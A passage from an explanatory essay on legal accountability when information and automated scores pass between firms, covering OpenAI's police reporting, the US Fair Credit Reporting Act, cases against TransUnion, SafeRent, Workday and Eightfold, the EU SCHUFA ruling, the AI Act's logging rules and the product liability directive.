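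- Michael Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, would have companies disclose more about how they handle such cases and would not widen police reporting.

The case for a lower threshold is that wrongly ignoring a threat can lead to many deaths, while wrongly reporting one may lead only to an awkward conversation with an officer. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company reviews 10,000 accounts flagged for violence in a year, and that ten belong to future attackers. It reports 50 users under a strict rule, including three of the attackers, and 5,000 under a loose rule, including nine. The loose rule therefore finds six more attackers with 4,950 more reports, which would take about 22 years of police work if each report took an officer one day. Many people would think that worthwhile if the police could stop even one massacre.

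But 4,944 harmless people would also come to police attention, some for writing a short story and others for admitting to a frightening thought. The Fargo case shows that an investigation can go badly wrong even when the first institution sends only a lead. People may also stop confiding in a chatbot that might have persuaded them to get help. The Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms' *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* objects that a company cannot find the conversations the bill covers without monitoring a vast number of lawful ones. OpenAI already scans chats for signs of violence, so the bill would affect what happens to its users because of monitoring more than whether they are monitored.

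The June 2025 rule now looks too strict, and OpenAI has effectively conceded this by saying it would report the same account today. A legal duty would have one clear advantage over a company's own policy: it would apply to every company. OpenAI says that Van Rootselaar, annoyed by ChatGPT's cautious answers, wrote that she would switch to another AI model, and that her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90%. However, if lawmakers copied the rules for child abuse material, with fines for failing to report and almost no penalty for a useless report, they would probably get a similar flood of bad reports. They could instead require a person to review the chats first and send the relevant passages along with any doubts.

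### What police can request, and chats that leave no log

Companies also hand over chats when the police ask for them. Under OpenAI's current policy (2026), US police need a warrant or its equivalent to obtain the content of chats, and at least a subpoena for other user data. OpenAI can release data without either in an emergency that threatens someone's life. If police ask it to preserve an account, it does so for 90 days and can extend this by another 90. Without such a request, the records may no longer exist, according to the policy. Police in another country may have to go through a slow treaty process to get the data, so they have a strong reason to send the preservation request first. Lee notes that Canadian police can demand preservation without going to a judge if they reasonably suspect an offence.

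In the second half of 2025, OpenAI received 75 government requests for content and disclosed data in response to 62. It also received ten emergency requests and disclosed data in response to one. In the first half of 2026, it received 146 content requests and 28 emergency requests, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*. The same page lists 126,597 reports of suspected child exploitation, but not the number of users OpenAI reported to police as potentially violent. That number would help show whether the relaxed criteria have produced a few more referrals or thousands.

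OpenAI says it notifies users before giving their data to a government that has demanded it, unless notice would be illegal or dangerous. Its policy contains no such promise for referrals the company makes on its own initiative. A banned user can appeal, but someone the company has wrongly reported may not know there is anything to correct.

Business customers with zero-retention agreements avoid many of these problems. A hospital may have good reason not to want an AI company to store its patients' details, since stored records can leak. Wang's order could not have preserved those chats because they were never stored. Software can still check each message as it arrives, but an employee who receives an alert cannot read the earlier conversation, which OpenAI considers important for telling a threat from a story.

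Later inquiries then depend on the customer's own records. If the vendor in the port case had run its software on another company's model with zero retention, and had kept nothing itself, no court order could recover the reason for the 0.62. European rules set minimum periods for keeping some logs, which limits how far a customer can rely on having none. Elsewhere, an AI company could keep the time of each request, the version of the model and a hash of the answer, without the text. The company could not reconstruct a lost answer, but if the customer later produced a copy in court, the company could use the hash to check whether anyone had altered it.

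## Scores sold to many employers, landlords and lenders

OpenAI doesn't promise to tell users when it reports them to the police on its own initiative, but a bank that refuses someone a loan because of a credit report has to tell the applicant and name the company that supplied the report. The US Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 imposes that duty. It is probably the oldest law still in use that divides responsibility among firms that pass each other information about people. In 2026 job applicants asked a court to apply the Act to AI hiring scores.

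### Who owes what under the Act

The *Fair Credit Reporting Act* (Federal Trade Commission copy, 2018) defines a *consumer report* as any communication from a consumer reporting agency about a person's finances, character, reputation or way of living that somebody will use to decide on credit, insurance, a job or a similar benefit. The agency, such as TransUnion, is the report's originator. The Act calls those who supply the agency's data *furnishers* and those who receive its reports *users*.

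- **Furnishers**, such as lenders and debt collectors, may not supply information they have good reason to believe is wrong. A furnisher that gives consumers an address for complaints escapes this rule, and then has to stop only after a consumer has correctly told it of the error. It must also tell the agency about any mistake it discovers itself.
- **Agencies** must follow "reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy". They must check who their customers are and have them certify what they want the reports for. When a consumer disputes an item, the agency has 30 days to investigate, or up to 45 if the consumer sends more information in the meantime.
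- **Users** who turn someone down, even partly because of a report, must say so, name the agency, and explain the person's right to a free copy and to a dispute. An employer generally needs the applicant's written permission to obtain the report, and must hand over a copy before rejecting the applicant because of it.

An agency that cannot verify a disputed item must delete it, so the consumer doesn't have to prove it false. In Diaz Ortiz's immigration case, by contrast, the Board held it against him that the Boston police had kept his entry.

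The Act also addresses the accountability horizon by requiring a company that buys a report to resell it to tell the agency who the final user is and what the user wants it for. Under this rule, the fusion center in the port case would have had to tell the vendor about the port authority.

Agencies may not report most unfavourable items after seven years, or bankruptcies after ten, but they may report criminal convictions indefinitely. These limits don't stop agencies from storing older items, and they don't apply to reports for jobs paying $75,000 or more.

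### One wrong entry

Suppose a lender mistakenly reports that a nurse has stopped paying a loan that belongs to another woman with the same name. The agency adds the debt to the nurse's file in October 2025. A landlord and a hospital both turn her down because of the debt, and neither tells her why. In June 2026 a bank refuses her a car loan and sends the required notice.

The nurse gets her free copy, finds the debt and disputes it on 10 June. The agency must pass her dispute to the lender within five business days. The lender must investigate and, if it finds the mistake, tell every other nationwide agency it reported the debt to. On 8 July the agency deletes the entry. The agency must have procedures to stop the entry from reappearing, and can restore it only if the lender certifies that the entry is accurate.

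So the correction reaches the other agencies without further effort from the nurse, but it does not automatically reach the people who have already relied on the report.

| Report sent | Recipient | Will the agency name the recipient if she asks in June? | Must the agency tell the recipient about the deletion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 November 2025 | Landlord | Yes, because it must list recipients from the past year | No, because the report is more than six months old |
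| 20 January 2026 | Hospital | Yes, because for jobs it must list the past two years | Only if she asks; the limit for jobs is two years |
| 1 June 2026 | Bank | Yes | Only if she asks |

The agency would therefore tell the nurse that the landlord had received the false report, but would not have to tell the landlord that the report was false. The Act also doesn't require any of the three to reconsider, and by July other people probably have the flat and the job.

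The nurse's right to compensation also has gaps. If the agency had been careless, she could sue it for her actual losses. If it had broken the law wilfully, she could instead claim between $100 and $1,000 without proving a loss, and perhaps punitive damages. She could probably sue the hospital for not showing her the report, but under the Act's text, it appears that only regulators could act against the landlord for not giving her notice. She could sue the lender under the Act only for mishandling the dispute after the agency had passed it on, not for the original mistake.

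Each firm is liable only for its own failures, not for the whole loss as it would be under joint and several liability. If the agency's procedures were reasonable and the lender handled the dispute properly, neither would owe her anything for the lost flat. The Act does much more to help her get the entry explained and corrected than to help her get compensation.

### How often the files were wrong

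An FTC study from 2012 measured errors in credit reports from the three largest agencies. Its 1,001 participants matched the general public in demographics and credit scores. A member of the study team helped them review 2,968 reports, and they disputed possible errors using the Act's procedure. FICO, which develops the scores of that name, then recalculated the participants' scores.

One participant in four found an error that might affect a score, and one in five got an agency to correct at least one. Slightly more than one in ten saw a score change, so roughly half of those who obtained a correction saw no change. The change exceeded 25 points for about one in 20 participants, and 100 points for one in 250. That last figure is very uncertain because it represents only about four people. The FTC concluded that 5% of consumers had errors that could make them pay more for things like car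 loans and insurance.

Four out of five people who filed disputes got some change to their report, though some changes may have been deletions of correct items that nobody could verify. In a follow-up, the FTC found that most people who had reported an unresolved error still believed at least one disputed item was wrong.

These numbers are old, and they concern credit files rather than hiring or tenant scores. But the method would be hard to repeat for hiring software, because it depended on participants being able to read their own files, and a job applicant who never sees her score can't identify errors in it.

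### Alerts that TransUnion never sent

In February 2011 Sergio Ramirez and his wife chose a car at a Nissan dealership in California. The dealer ran a credit check, and a salesman told Ramirez that he was on a "terrorist list". His wife had to buy the car in her own name.

TransUnion sold an extra service that compared customers with the Treasury Department's list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), the service compared only first and last names. This was the same mistake as in the port case, made thousands of times. Checking dates of birth would have cleared many of the people it flagged. TransUnion regarded each result as a "potential match", but it put an alert on Ramirez's report, in capital letters, that his name matched one in the database.

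Ramirez sued for himself and 8,184 others who had received similar letters from TransUnion about a possible match. A jury awarded them more than $60 million, which an appeals court cut to about $40 million. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that most of them could not sue in federal court because they had suffered no concrete harm.

Both sides agreed that TransUnion gave potential creditors the reports of 1,853 people during the seven months the case covered. The Court held that those people could seek damages over the inaccurate reports because the harm resembled defamation. TransUnion objected that "potential match" was technically true, but the Court held that being labeled a potential terrorist was close enough to being labeled a terrorist. A caveat may therefore not protect an originator from a lawsuit.

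The other 6,332 people had the same alert in their files, but TransUnion had not sent it to a creditor in those months. The Court compared them to someone whose enemy writes a defamatory letter and leaves it in a desk drawer. Limiting the award to the first group would reduce it from $40 million to about $9 million, at the appeals court's rate of about $4,921 per person.

The desk drawer comparison seems weak because TransUnion keeps files in order to sell them. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote in dissent that the company's conduct had "long merited legal redress" (Barker, 2021, *Supreme Court Limits Consumer Suits in Win for TransUnion*). Justice Elena Kagan objected that Congress had expressly allowed these people to sue. The majority worried that without a requirement of real harm, Congress could let anybody sue any company for any breach of the law.

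For AI outputs, the ruling means that a person with a false flag in a company's database may be unable to seek damages in federal court until the company passes it on. A regulator can act sooner, and a court might still order a company to prevent an imminent harm. The ruling also makes records of handoffs more valuable. The nurse could prove that her report had gone out because the agency had to give her a list of recipients, but the crane operator had no right to such a list.

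### SafeRent and the landlord's final decision

SafeRent sells landlords a score for each rental applicant. Two Massachusetts women, Mary Louis and Monica Douglas, represented Black and Hispanic applicants who used housing vouchers, public subsidies that pay part of the rent. They argued that the score discriminated against these applicants.

Cohen Milstein, one of the firms that represented them, says that the score did not account for vouchers and that landlords could not adjust it. Housing authorities pay, on average, more than 73% of a voucher holder's rent directly to the landlord. At that rate, the tenant of a $2,000 apartment would owe about $540 a month, and an old credit card debt is very weak evidence about whether the housing authority will pay the other $1,460.

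According to ABC News' *Class action lawsuit on AI-related discrimination reaches final settlement*, SafeRent argued that it should not be liable because landlords made the final decision. The plaintiffs and the US Justice Department replied that the algorithm still affected who got housing. In July 2023 the court largely refused to dismiss the case, according to the National Consumer Law Center's *Louis et al v. Saferent Solutions, LLC et al* (2022). The EU's highest court went further, treating a company that calculates a credit score as making the decision itself when lenders rely heavily on the score.

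SafeRent's defence has some merit, since a landlord could have ignored the score. But landlords buy scores to avoid judging each applicant from scratch, and a landlord who didn't know that the score didn't account for vouchers had no particular reason to overrule it.

The parties settled for $2.275 million, and the court approved the settlement on 20 November 2024. The U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts (2024) defined one group of beneficiaries as Black and Hispanic voucher holders whom landlords in the state had refused since May 2020 because of their SafeRent score. For five years, SafeRent must also restrict its use of scores. A landlord who wants one must certify that the applicant does not currently receive a voucher, according to Bloomberg Law's *SafeRent’s $2.3 Million Deal in AI Screening Tool Suit Approved* (2024). As with the certificates of purpose in the 1970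 Act, SafeRent has to ask, and a landlord who lies is responsible for the misuse. Because the case settled, no court decided whether the score was discriminatory.

### Workday as the employers' agent

Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's software to screen applicants. According to *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026), every company rejected him, often within minutes and frequently before anyone there had opened his application. In February 2023 he sued Workday, but none of the employers.

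US discrimination law mainly binds employers, but it defines an employer to include "any agent". The law firm Seyfarth reported that in July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let Mobley argue that Workday was the employers' agent, but dismissed his claim that it was an employment agency. She reasoned that an employer cannot escape responsibility for discrimination by handing its hiring to another company. Arguably, the company that takes over the hiring should not escape responsibility either.

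The argument depends on how much of the hiring the employers handed over. A company that sold them a spreadsheet would hardly be their agent, even if they used it to reject people. A company whose software rejects applicants before an employee sees them looks much more like a recruiter. When Lin ruled, nobody had established which description fitted Workday. JD Supra's *OFCCP Week In Review* (2024) pointed out that nobody had found that the software discriminated against anyone, either. Mobley's rejections could have had other causes, such as strong competition.

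The court in Mobley v. Workday has since conditionally allowed other applicants to join the age discrimination claim, according to Maynard Nexsen's *Emerging Liability for AI-Driven Hiring Tools* (2026). An order of 6 March 2026 attracted a lot of comment, but Bussing's *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* (2026) found that it changed very little.

On 22 June Lin granted parts of Workday's motion to dismiss but allowed claims under California's discrimination law to proceed. The plaintiffs had adequately alleged a link to the state because Workday designs and runs its screening tools there, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood (2026) in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. In July it was still undecided whether a vendor is liable for its customers' hiring, as Fellows (2026) stressed in *The Workday AI litigation moves forward*.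 Even if Workday lost, rejected applicants could still sue the employers.

### Are Eightfold's scores consumer reports?

Two applicants sued another hiring company, Eightfold, in January 2026, saying that it kept reports on them secret. Unlike Mobley, who has to show discrimination, they do not claim that the software was biased.

Eightfold allegedly collected data on more than a billion workers, scored applicants from zero to five, and discarded those with low scores before a person saw their applications, according to National Law Review's *AI Hiring Under Fire* (2026). The plaintiffs suing Eightfold argue that each score, with the profile behind it, is a consumer report, which would have given them the right to know about it and correct any mistakes. Bloomberg Government's *Eightfold AI Sued Over ‘Hidden’ Reports on Job Applicants* (2026) lists Bayer, Chevron and Microsoft among Eightfold's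 customers.

In April Eightfold asked the court to dismiss the case. It argued that employers use its software internally to analyse information that applicants have provided, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026). On this view, the score never passes from one firm to another, and Eightfold supplies a tool rather than acting as a reporting agency. The company also denies scraping social media, according to Fisher Phillips, a law firm.

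Whether an applicant needs to check the data may depend on where they come from. If the software read only her CV, the employer would be judging information she had sent and already knew. If Eightfold added facts from elsewhere, she would need to check them, just as the nurse needed to check her credit file. Built In, a technology jobs site, reports that Eightfold says its data include career sites, job boards and LinkedIn. Even if an applicant wrote her own LinkedIn page, she may have done so years ago and for other readers.

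The Act covers firms that engage in "assembling or evaluating" information, so a firm that only scores people might be covered. But the firm must do this in order to furnish reports to third parties, and Eightfold says it only supplies a tool. In 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, said the Act can cover hiring scores, but such guidance does not bind courts. The case moved from state to federal court in March, and the court does not appear to have ruled on Eightfold's motion.

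If the plaintiffs won, an employer would have to show applicants the report before rejecting them. But the Act lets an agency leave "risk scores or predictors" out of the file a consumer requests. It has a separate rule for credit scores, which lets the consumer ask for the score and up to four main factors that lowered it. An applicant who asked Eightfold directly might therefore see the facts in her profile without learning how they produced a score of two out of five.

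### What the Act would change in other chains

If similar rules had covered the port case, the port authority would have had to tell the crane operator that its information came from the fusion center. He could then have seen the flag and disputed it. The vendor had deleted its log, which left him without evidence. Under such rules the deletion would have helped him, because the center could not have verified the flag and would have had to remove it.

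This would also give the center a good reason to keep logs as long as it keeps flags, because without the logs, a dangerous person could get a true warning deleted just by disputing it.

The rules would fit police work less well. Detectives can't send a suspect a copy of the evidence before they arrest her, and the Act allows federal agencies to delay notice in some national security investigations. A 30-day deadline may be tolerable for a car loan, but Angela Lipps would have spent those 30 days in jail. Still, a duty to disclose which picture West Fargo had searched, and to verify the match or withdraw it, could have shortened her 163 days in jail considerably.

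### One model's error at every employer

The Act works best when the mistake is in the information on file. The nurse's agency could delete the false debt once and stop it from harming her at every lender that later bought a report. If the mistake is in the model, she may have no false information to dispute.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that ten employers each screen the same 1,000 qualified people and wrongly reject 20% of them. If the employers use separate systems whose errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject a particular person is 0.2 to the tenth power, or about one in ten million, so everyone almost certainly passes at least one screening. If all ten use one model with the same settings, the same 200 people fail every screening.

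Each employer wrongly rejects 200 people in both cases, so an employer that audited its own hiring would find the same error rate and could not tell whether its rejected applicants had any chance elsewhere. Real employers want different things and may adjust the software, so the overlap would usually be smaller. But even a partial overlap could shut some people out of much of a job market, and they could not tell this from bad luck.

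The vendor is the only firm in this example that could compare results across all ten employers. The Act does not clearly require it to do so, because the duty of accuracy concerns information about an individual. Treating the vendor as the employers' agent would give it a stronger reason to check, at least for discrimination by race, age or disability. It would be less help to 200 people whom the model rejected because of an unusual job title.

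Fixing the model would help only with future applications. To find the 200 people, the vendor would have to rerun their old applications, which it or the employers would need to have kept.

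## European rules for scores, logs and defective software

In December 2023 the EU's highest court rejected the argument of SCHUFA, a German credit agency, that lenders, not its score, decided who got credit. SafeRent made much the same argument to an American court, saying that landlords, not its score, decided who got a flat.

### The SCHUFA ruling

A lender turned down a woman, known in the case as OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the agency for the data it held on her and asked it to erase entries she said were wrong. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but refused to disclose which facts it had used and how much weight each carried, because it considered these trade secrets. It added that its customers made the decisions. The data protection commissioner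 for the state of Hesse rejected her complaint, so she went to court.

The case depended on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 bans decisions based solely on automated processing that significantly affect a person. It allows exceptions if the decision is necessary for a contract with that person, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Even then, the person has a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

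If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, OQ could not have obtained that information. SCHUFA would not have owed it to her because it had decided nothing, and the lender would not have known how SCHUFA calculated the score. The Court closed this gap by holding that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low. SCHUFA argued that the case was pointless, partly because it had already erased the disputed score, but the Court heard it anyway.

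It is unclear how strongly a recipient must draw on a score before the agency that produced it counts as having made an automated decision. Suppose an agency sends the same low scores to two banks. One bank refuses 97 of every 100 applicants with those scores, while the other refuses 60 because its staff also look at payslips and savings. The agency has probably made an automated decision about the first bank's applicants, but perhaps not about the second's. Its duties therefore depend on how each bank uses the score, which the agency may be unable to see.

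Verfassungsblog (2023) questioned whether a score is a decision, and noted that the Court relied on the German court's account of how lenders behave. According to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, the ruling covers banks whose staff take part in the decision but almost always follow the score. That seems right, since otherwise a bank could avoid the ban by having an employee confirm each automated refusal.

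The Court also left open whether SCHUFA's scoring was lawful. The German court had to decide whether a German statute authorised it, and had serious doubts, partly because the statute regulates the use of scores, not their calculation. Without an exception, SCHUFA would be breaking the ban even if no one complained.

An Austrian phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. In February 2025 the Court held that the credit agency had to give the customer an understandable account of the procedure and principles it actually applied to the data. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

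### Controllers and processors

The GDPR assigns duties according to what each firm decides. A *controller* decides why and how to use personal data, and *joint controllers* decide this together. A *processor* handles data for a controller and on its instructions, as a company does when it stores an agency's files. SCHUFA and the lender were separate controllers, since SCHUFA decided how to score people and the lender decided what to do with the scores. A contract alone does not determine a firm's role. If the storage company began selling scores based on the files, it would become a controller for that use.

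These roles affect who pays. Article 82 of the GDPR lets people recover damages, for distress as well as lost money, if a breach of the regulation harmed them. Controllers and processors involved in the same processing and responsible for the harm are each liable for all of it, and whichever pays can recover the others' shares. A controller avoids liability only if it proves that it was not in any way responsible. A processor is liable only if it broke a duty the GDPR places on processors or departed from the controller's lawful instructions.

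An agency that calculates a score and a bank that acts on it are less clearly involved in the same processing. If a court treated the calculation and the bank's use of the score as separate operations, each firm would be responsible only for its own.

The GDPR is clearer about corrections. A controller that corrects or erases data must tell every recipient of the data, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. The American agency in the nurse's case did not have to tell the landlord that her debt was false, whereas a European agency would normally have to do so even if she didn't ask. The landlord would still not have to offer her the flat.

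The EU court also takes a broader view of harm than the US Supreme Court took in TransUnion's case. It ruled in 2023 that a breach alone does not entitle anyone to damages, but that people can be compensated for harm however minor it is. In Europe, some of the 6,332 people whose terrorist alerts TransUnion had not sent to creditors might have recovered damages for distress if they could prove it.

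### The Dutch tax authority's fraud list

Public bodies must obey the GDPR too. From 2013 until early 2020, the Dutch tax authority kept a database of suspected fraud called FSV (Fraude Signalering Voorziening). It held entries on more than 270,000 people, many of whom did not know they were in it. It also recorded other agencies' requests for information about people. People the authority regarded as possible fraudsters could lose the chance to pay off a tax debt in instalments.

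The authority also passed information from the list to other public bodies. As with the Boston gang database, recipients could not easily tell whether anyone had investigated a suspicion.

In April 2022 the Dutch Data Protection Authority fined the tax authority €3.7 million for six violations. The largest part, €1 million, was for keeping the list without a legal basis. Another €750,000 was for incorrect and outdated entries, and €250,000 was for storing entries too long. The regulator also found that the tax authority had not properly defined the list's purpose, had secured it poorly, and had waited more than a year to consult its own data protection officer about the risks.

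The fine came to less than €14 for each person on the list. One part of the Dutch state paid it to another, and it compensated nobody. The people on the list probably benefited mainly from the investigation behind the fine, which publicly established that the tax authority should not have kept the list at all.

### Logs and suppliers under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" AI systems, including those used in hiring, credit assessment and police work. A database in which staff enter suspicions, like the tax authority's, is not the kind of system it mainly regulates. The Act calls the company that develops a system and puts it on the market the *provider*, and the organisation that uses it the *deployer*. In most of the chains described so far, the vendor would be the provider and the originator would be the deployer.

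A high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The rules are more specific for remote biometric identification, which includes many face searches. According to the text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the log must show at least:

- when each use began and ended;
- which database the system searched;
- the input that led to a match;
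- who verified the result.

A log like this would have shown that West Fargo had searched the photo on a fake ID. The rule does not require anyone to send the log with the match, though, so Fargo's detectives would still have had to ask for it. The Act also requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before the deployer acts on it. But EU or national law can exempt police from this requirement as disproportionate, so the safeguard may be missing where a mistake can put someone in jail.

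Providers and deployers must each keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. The vendor in the port case, which deleted its log after 90 days, would have broken this rule. OQ would have needed a longer period, because she complained to the Hesse commissioner in October 2018 and didn't get a decision until June 2020. A log of her score kept for only six months would have been deleted well before then.

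Firms may also struggle to prove that they keep the right logs. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* notes that most mid-sized companies have retention policies, but often cannot show that those policies cover a particular AI system or that anyone knows how to retrieve its logs. A bank that only receives a score from an agency is probably not a deployer of the agency's system, so it would have no log to keep.

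The Act also deals with companies that alter a system or find a new use for it. Under AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, a deployer or other company takes on the provider's duties if it does any of the following:

1. It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system.
2. It substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk.
3. It changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk, for example by using a general chatbot to rank job applicants.

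The original provider then stops being the provider of that system, but has to help the new provider. Since July 2026 the Act has specified that this help includes supplying technical documents, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing. This should give the new provider more information from further up the chain. However, the original provider owes none of this help if it has clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one. A chatbot company could therefore avoid the duty with one sentence in its terms, even if it had good reason to expect some customers to ignore that sentence.

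Companies that supply models, tools or other components for a high-risk system must agree in writing with the system's provider on what information and help they will give. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. Breaking these cooperation duties can now bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower cap for smaller companies. The Act does not give an injured person a right to compensation.

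Few of these duties apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The stated reasons were late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities. Some delay was reasonable, since companies can hardly follow unfinished standards.

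The exemption for older systems may matter more than the delay. If a provider lawfully sells one copy of a credit scoring system before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling that model afterwards without meeting the high-risk rules, as long as it does not significantly change the design. Older systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, but those for private lenders and employers have no such deadline. A provider may put off major improvements to an old system because they would end the exemption.

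### Defective software

The European Union's revised product liability law, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), makes manufacturers liable for some kinds of harm caused by defective products, even if they were not careless. It expressly counts software as a product. The directive applies to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. The original text applied only to products launched after that date, and the old directive covered only those launched before it, so neither would have covered a product launched on the day itself. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) fixed this in May.

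The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) defines a product as defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Its explanatory recitals add that a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, so a vendor could not rely on a caveat such as "confirm before use" if its software was dangerous in ordinary use. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour also remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

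The injured person must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. Once a claim is plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. If the defendant doesn't, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes a defect if the product obviously malfunctioned or did not meet a safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, such as a legal requirement to be able to keep logs. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the injured person need only show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. She does not have to explain how an AI system works. The defendant can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

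The Product Liability Directive gives an injured person three years to sue, starting when she knows, or should know, of the damage, the defect and who is liable. But the AI Act allows the log to be deleted after six months. The manufacturer can't disclose a deleted log, and the presumption about logging applies to products that weren't equipped to keep logs, not to products whose logs were later deleted. The directive also doesn't regulate disclosure by third parties, so if a company she isn't suing holds the log, she has to rely on national law to get it.

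The postponement of the AI Act lengthens another gap in the rules. For almost 20 months after the directive starts to apply, a manufacturer can launch a medical device containing high-risk AI without meeting the Act's logging rule. Unless another law requires logs, their absence will not create a presumption of defect.

Several firms can be liable for the same damage, including the manufacturer, the maker of a defective component that the manufacturer built in or allowed, and the importer if the manufacturer is outside the EU. Their liability is joint and several, and they cannot exclude it by contract or reduce it by showing that a third party also contributed to the damage. A distributor is liable if nobody can identify such a firm in the EU and the distributor does not name one, or its own supplier, within a month of the injured person's request.

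The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of private data. Financial loss, discrimination and invasion of privacy do not by themselves give rise to a claim, which excludes many of the harms described so far. Angela Lipps's time in jail would not have counted unless it had, for example, made her ill. The directive also excludes free, open-source software supplied outside any business, though a company that builds such software into its own product is liable for the result. An organisation that merely uses a product, such as a bank or a police force, is not a manufacturer, even if it acts carelessly.

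Member states had to write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. Germany's justice ministry published a draft law in September 2025. If a state misses the deadline, an injured person generally cannot rely on the directive against a private company and must use existing national law. Courts will interpret that law in line with the directive as far as they can. Outcomes may also differ between states that meet the deadline, because the directive lets each state decide whether a manufacturer is liable for some defects that nobody could have discovered at the time.

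### Why the AI Liability Directive was withdrawn

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in September 2022 to help people sue those who had supplied or used AI carelessly. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. If a claimant established that a defendant had been careless, courts could also have presumed, under certain conditions, that the carelessness had led to the AI's output. The directive could have helped people claim for harms outside product liability, including discrimination, where national law allowed damages for them.

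In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it formally did so that October. Industry groups had argued that the AI Act and the new product liability rules made the proposal unnecessary. Axel Voss, the German politician leading the European Parliament's work on it, opposed the withdrawal. The industry argument is fairly strong for injuries caused by defective software, but weaker when a bank misuses an accurate score, because the software has no defect and the AI Act provides no damages.

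### One misread comma

Suppose a woman in Lyon owes a phone company €300, which its records show in the French style as "300,00". A developer's scoring software, launched in January 2028, ignores the comma and reads the debt as €30,000. On 1 March a credit agency uses the software to score her and sends the low score to a bank, which refuses nearly everyone with such a score. She takes out a loan elsewhere that costs her €4,000 more.

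| Firm | Explaining | Correcting | Paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Owes her no explanation under the GDPR if it never handled her data | Must fix the software, as its provider under the AI Act | Nothing under the product liability directive, because her loss is purely financial |
| Agency | Must explain how it reached the score, because the bank drew strongly on it | Must correct the score and tell the bank | Up to €4,000, if she proves that it broke the GDPR and so caused her loss |
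| Bank | Must tell her that it relied on a credit database | Must correct its copy, but need not offer the loan | Probably nothing, if it proves that it was not responsible for the error |

Her best claim is therefore against the agency, although the developer made the mistake. The agency might reply that it had tested the software with reasonable care. If it lost, it could try to recover the money from the developer, but their contract might limit how much it could recover.

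If she first questions the refusal in October, seven months after the score, the agency may already have deleted the log. The phone company's records would still show a debt of €300, but she would need other evidence that the software had read it as €30,000. If the developer had fixed the bug by then, the current version would produce the right score and make her complaint look mistaken.

The result would be very different if the same bug made a hospital's dosing software ignore a comma and turn 2,5 milligrams into 25, because an injured patient could use the product liability directive. The patient could sue the developer without proving carelessness, and would probably benefit from the presumption for an obvious malfunction. The developer could not reduce what it owed the patient by blaming the nurse who gave the dose.

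### Too many rules, or too few?

Companies complain that these laws are expensive and overlap. The agency in Lyon's case would need one set of records for the GDPR and another for the AI Act, and might answer to a different regulator for each. These costs are hardest on small firms, which have fewer customers to spread them over. Lawmakers conceded in the 2026 amendment that complying with the AI Act was more burdensome than expected. The amendment removes some duplication. For instance, deployers that must assess a system's effects on fundamental rights can refer to the assessment they have already made under the GDPR.

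That kind of change saves work without taking anything from the people the systems affect. But the three laws overlap much less than they appear to when someone is harmed. The woman in Lyon can get compensation under the GDPR but not under the product liability directive, and the AI Act only helps to preserve her evidence. Removing any one of the three would save firms money but leave either her or the patient worse off.

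Consumers can object that all three sets of rules still leave large gaps. A person who loses a job or a loan has to bring her complaint under privacy or discrimination law. The system may be exempt because of its age, and the log may be gone before she knows she needs it. The last problem would be fairly cheap to fix. Lenders and employers know when they reject someone, and the people they reject are much more likely to complain than those they accept. The Act could require firms to keep the logs of rejections until the time for a claim runs out, and let them delete the rest after six months.

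## Chains of AI agents and records of where an output came from

The woman in Lyon needed one firm's log to prove that its software had ignored a comma. Tracing an error is harder when several firms each run an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks with little supervision. Suppose a shop orders 500 shelf brackets that must each hold 80 kilograms. Its agent prepares the order, a manufacturer's agent has the brackets made, an inspection company's agent checks them, and a haulier's agent ships them. The shelves collapse because the brackets hold only 50 kilograms.

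The shop's agent may have ordered the wrong brackets, or the manufacturer's agent may have misread a correct order. An inspection agent that compared the brackets only with the manufacturer's paperwork would have passed them either way. Nobody has a record of the whole chain, so an investigator would probably start with the reports that the four agents filed.

### An auditor that relied on the agents' suspicions

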